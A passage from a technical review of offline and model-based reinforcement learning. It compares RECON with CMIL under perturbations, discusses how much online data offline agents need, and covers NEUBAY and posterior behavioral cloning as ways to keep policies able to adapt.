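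In a simple maze, the estimates of recoverability correlated strongly with whether the agent actually returned. The disagreement signal was less reliable, tracking the model's error well near the expert's paths but only weakly a little farther out, where the explorer is supposed to work.

### Results on eight tasks

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL on eight simulated tasks, with the same demonstrations and the same number of real steps for both. They then disturbed the trained policies with action noise, with delays of one or two steps, and with pushes, weaker motors or changes in mass and friction. Hopper and Walker figures are returns and the others are success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. Each cell gives CMIL's result first and RECON's second:

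| Task | Normal conditions | Action noise | Delay | Pushes and altered physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 906 → 909 | 863 → 882 | 409 → 596 | 864 → 916 |
| Walker | 421 → 594 | 402 → 573 | 133 → 185 | 379 → 515 |
| Open a drawer | 100 → 100 | 100 → 96.7 | 95.0 → 96.7 | 100 → 92.6 |
| Close a faucet | 30.0 → 70.0 | 15.0 → 75.0 | 5.0 → 85.0 | 15.6 → 66.1 |
| Press a handle | 75.0 → 70.0 | 67.5 → 77.5 | 80.0 → 80.0 | 77.8 → 86.1 |
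| Hammer a nail | 0 → 2.5 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 8.3 → 26.3 | 10.0 → 3.9 |
| U-Maze | 40.0 → 45.0 | 31.7 → 38.3 | 36.7 → 44.2 | 32.5 → 38.3 |
| PointMaze | 41.3 → 100 | 42.0 → 99.0 | 30.3 → 100 | 16.0 → 47.0 |

The gap in CMIL's data is clearest in PointMaze. At one of the turns, CMIL collected little data beside the expert's path, while RECON collected more. When momentum carried CMIL's agent wide at that turn, it ran into the wall.

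The Hopper results support the argument about recovery most directly. The two methods perform equally well in normal conditions, but RECON's return is 46% higher when actions are delayed. The drawer task is slight evidence against the argument, since both methods are perfect in normal conditions and RECON is a little worse under noise and pushes.

Three seeds are few, and the table has no measure of spread. If one run fails completely instead of succeeding, the average success rate falls by 33 points. In normal conditions, only the gains on the faucet and PointMaze are larger than that. Some figures also look like chance. RECON closed the faucet more often with a delay than without one, and CMIL drove in the nail only when something disturbed it. Small differences, such as the drop from 75% to 70% on the handle, therefore mean little. Chen, Wang and colleagues state that RECON beat CMIL on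 the handle and that its gain on the hammer was particularly pronounced, but their table does not support these claims.

To test whether recoverability matters, they removed G and gave the explorer a bonus for disagreement alone, at half the weight because G normally shrinks the bonus. The agent still learned well at first but ended up worse, most clearly on Walker and PointMaze. In a separate measurement, this explorer reduced the ensemble's uncertainty about the main policy's usual transitions more slowly than V-MAIL's policy, which gets no exploration bonus. Exploring unfamiliar transitions can therefore be a poor use of real steps if many of them are irrelevant to the task.

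RECON's model was also more accurate on most tasks. Its error in predicting 15 steps of an expert trajectory was 38% lower than CMIL's on PointMaze and 20% lower on Hopper. But the gains in accuracy did not match the gains in success. The error fell by 7% on the faucet, where success more than doubled, and by 24% on the handle, where success did not improve. The recovery states may matter more than accuracy on the expert's path, as RECON's argument implies, or the success rates may be too noisy to compare.

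The explorer increased the number of stored parameters by 18% and slowed training by about 4%. RECON would have a larger drawback outside the simulator, because it deliberately takes the robot into poorly understood states, relying on a prediction that the robot can recover.

### How much real data an offline agent needs

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that an agent's own experience is hard to replace. The researchers trained DreamerV3, a standard world-model algorithm, on 31 simulated tasks with known rewards. One agent collected a million steps of experience as it learned. Another trained only on the first agent's complete recordings and often did much worse.

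This happens because each policy exploits different errors in its model. The first agent visits states where its model is too optimistic, and the data it collects there corrects those errors. The same data doesn't correct the errors of a second agent that started from different random weights. In a small maze, the states on the first agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the data. The median was 54.5 for the second agent's route, and that agent never reached the goal.

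Training on the later half of the recordings, which contains the most skilled behavior, made this worse. Recordings from an agent that explored for its own sake helped, but on the hardest tasks they contained too much irrelevant behavior, and a mixture of task reward and exploration bonus worked better.

Adding the second agent's own experience, equal to 10% of the recorded data, usually restored its performance. For a million recorded steps, that means 100,000 steps in the real environment. Chen, Shi and colleagues then let the agent collect data only when its model's predictions were much less accurate on its current rollouts than on its training data. This reduced the average amount collected to 5.7%, though the check requires regular test runs in the real environment.

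None of these agents had an uncertainty penalty, so the experiments show how badly offline training can fail without one, but not that a penalized agent would have failed too. They are better evidence for collecting varied data than against conservatism.

### Policies that can still adapt

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question the penalty itself, using the example of a choice between two slot machines. The data contain many plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time, and none of the second. If the penalty is large enough, the agent always plays the first machine.

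Suppose another agent uses 10 of its 100 plays to test the second machine and then picks the better one. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, this agent wins about 90 times instead of 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times. Testing the unknown machine therefore risks a small loss for a large possible gain, provided that a bad play does no lasting damage.

The NEUBAY algorithm treats each network in an ensemble as one possible environment and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. The policy can infer from recent events which environment it is in. NEUBAY subtracts no penalty, but it stops a rollout when the networks disagree too much. The rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps, which limits overestimation because errors in the estimated value of the final state count for less. At γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5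 steps and 0.08 after 256. On 33 datasets with known rewards, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. It did best with low-quality data, and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage.

In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to any policy that will keep learning after deployment. They argue that offline training should preserve such a policy's ability to try uncertain actions and correct mistakes, because an action with almost no probability is hard to rediscover later. They accept that moderate conservatism may still be necessary, and that the case for it is strongest when the stakes are high. For example, a surgical robot cannot safely learn by trying untested movements on patients.

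The same problem can arise without any penalty. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that BC can lose actions the demonstrator uses. If an expert takes an action 10% of the time in some state, and the data contain five visits to that state, there is a 59% chance that the action never appears. BC then gives it a probability of zero, and fine-tuning on the policy's own rollouts may never discover it.

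Wagenmaker and colleagues address this by averaging over all the expert policies that could have produced the data. With two possible actions and no initial preference between them, an action missing from five recordings gets a probability of 1/7, and one missing from 1,000 gets about 1/1,000. The policy therefore still tries a range of actions where data are scarce and copies the expert closely elsewhere. They report that this made later reinforcement learning more effective on simulated and real robots without weakening the initial policy.

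That later stage requires rewards, as NEUBAY does. An imitator would have to use a learned reward. A conservative learned reward, such as CLARE's, gives low values to actions missing from the data, so it would discourage the actions this method keeps available.
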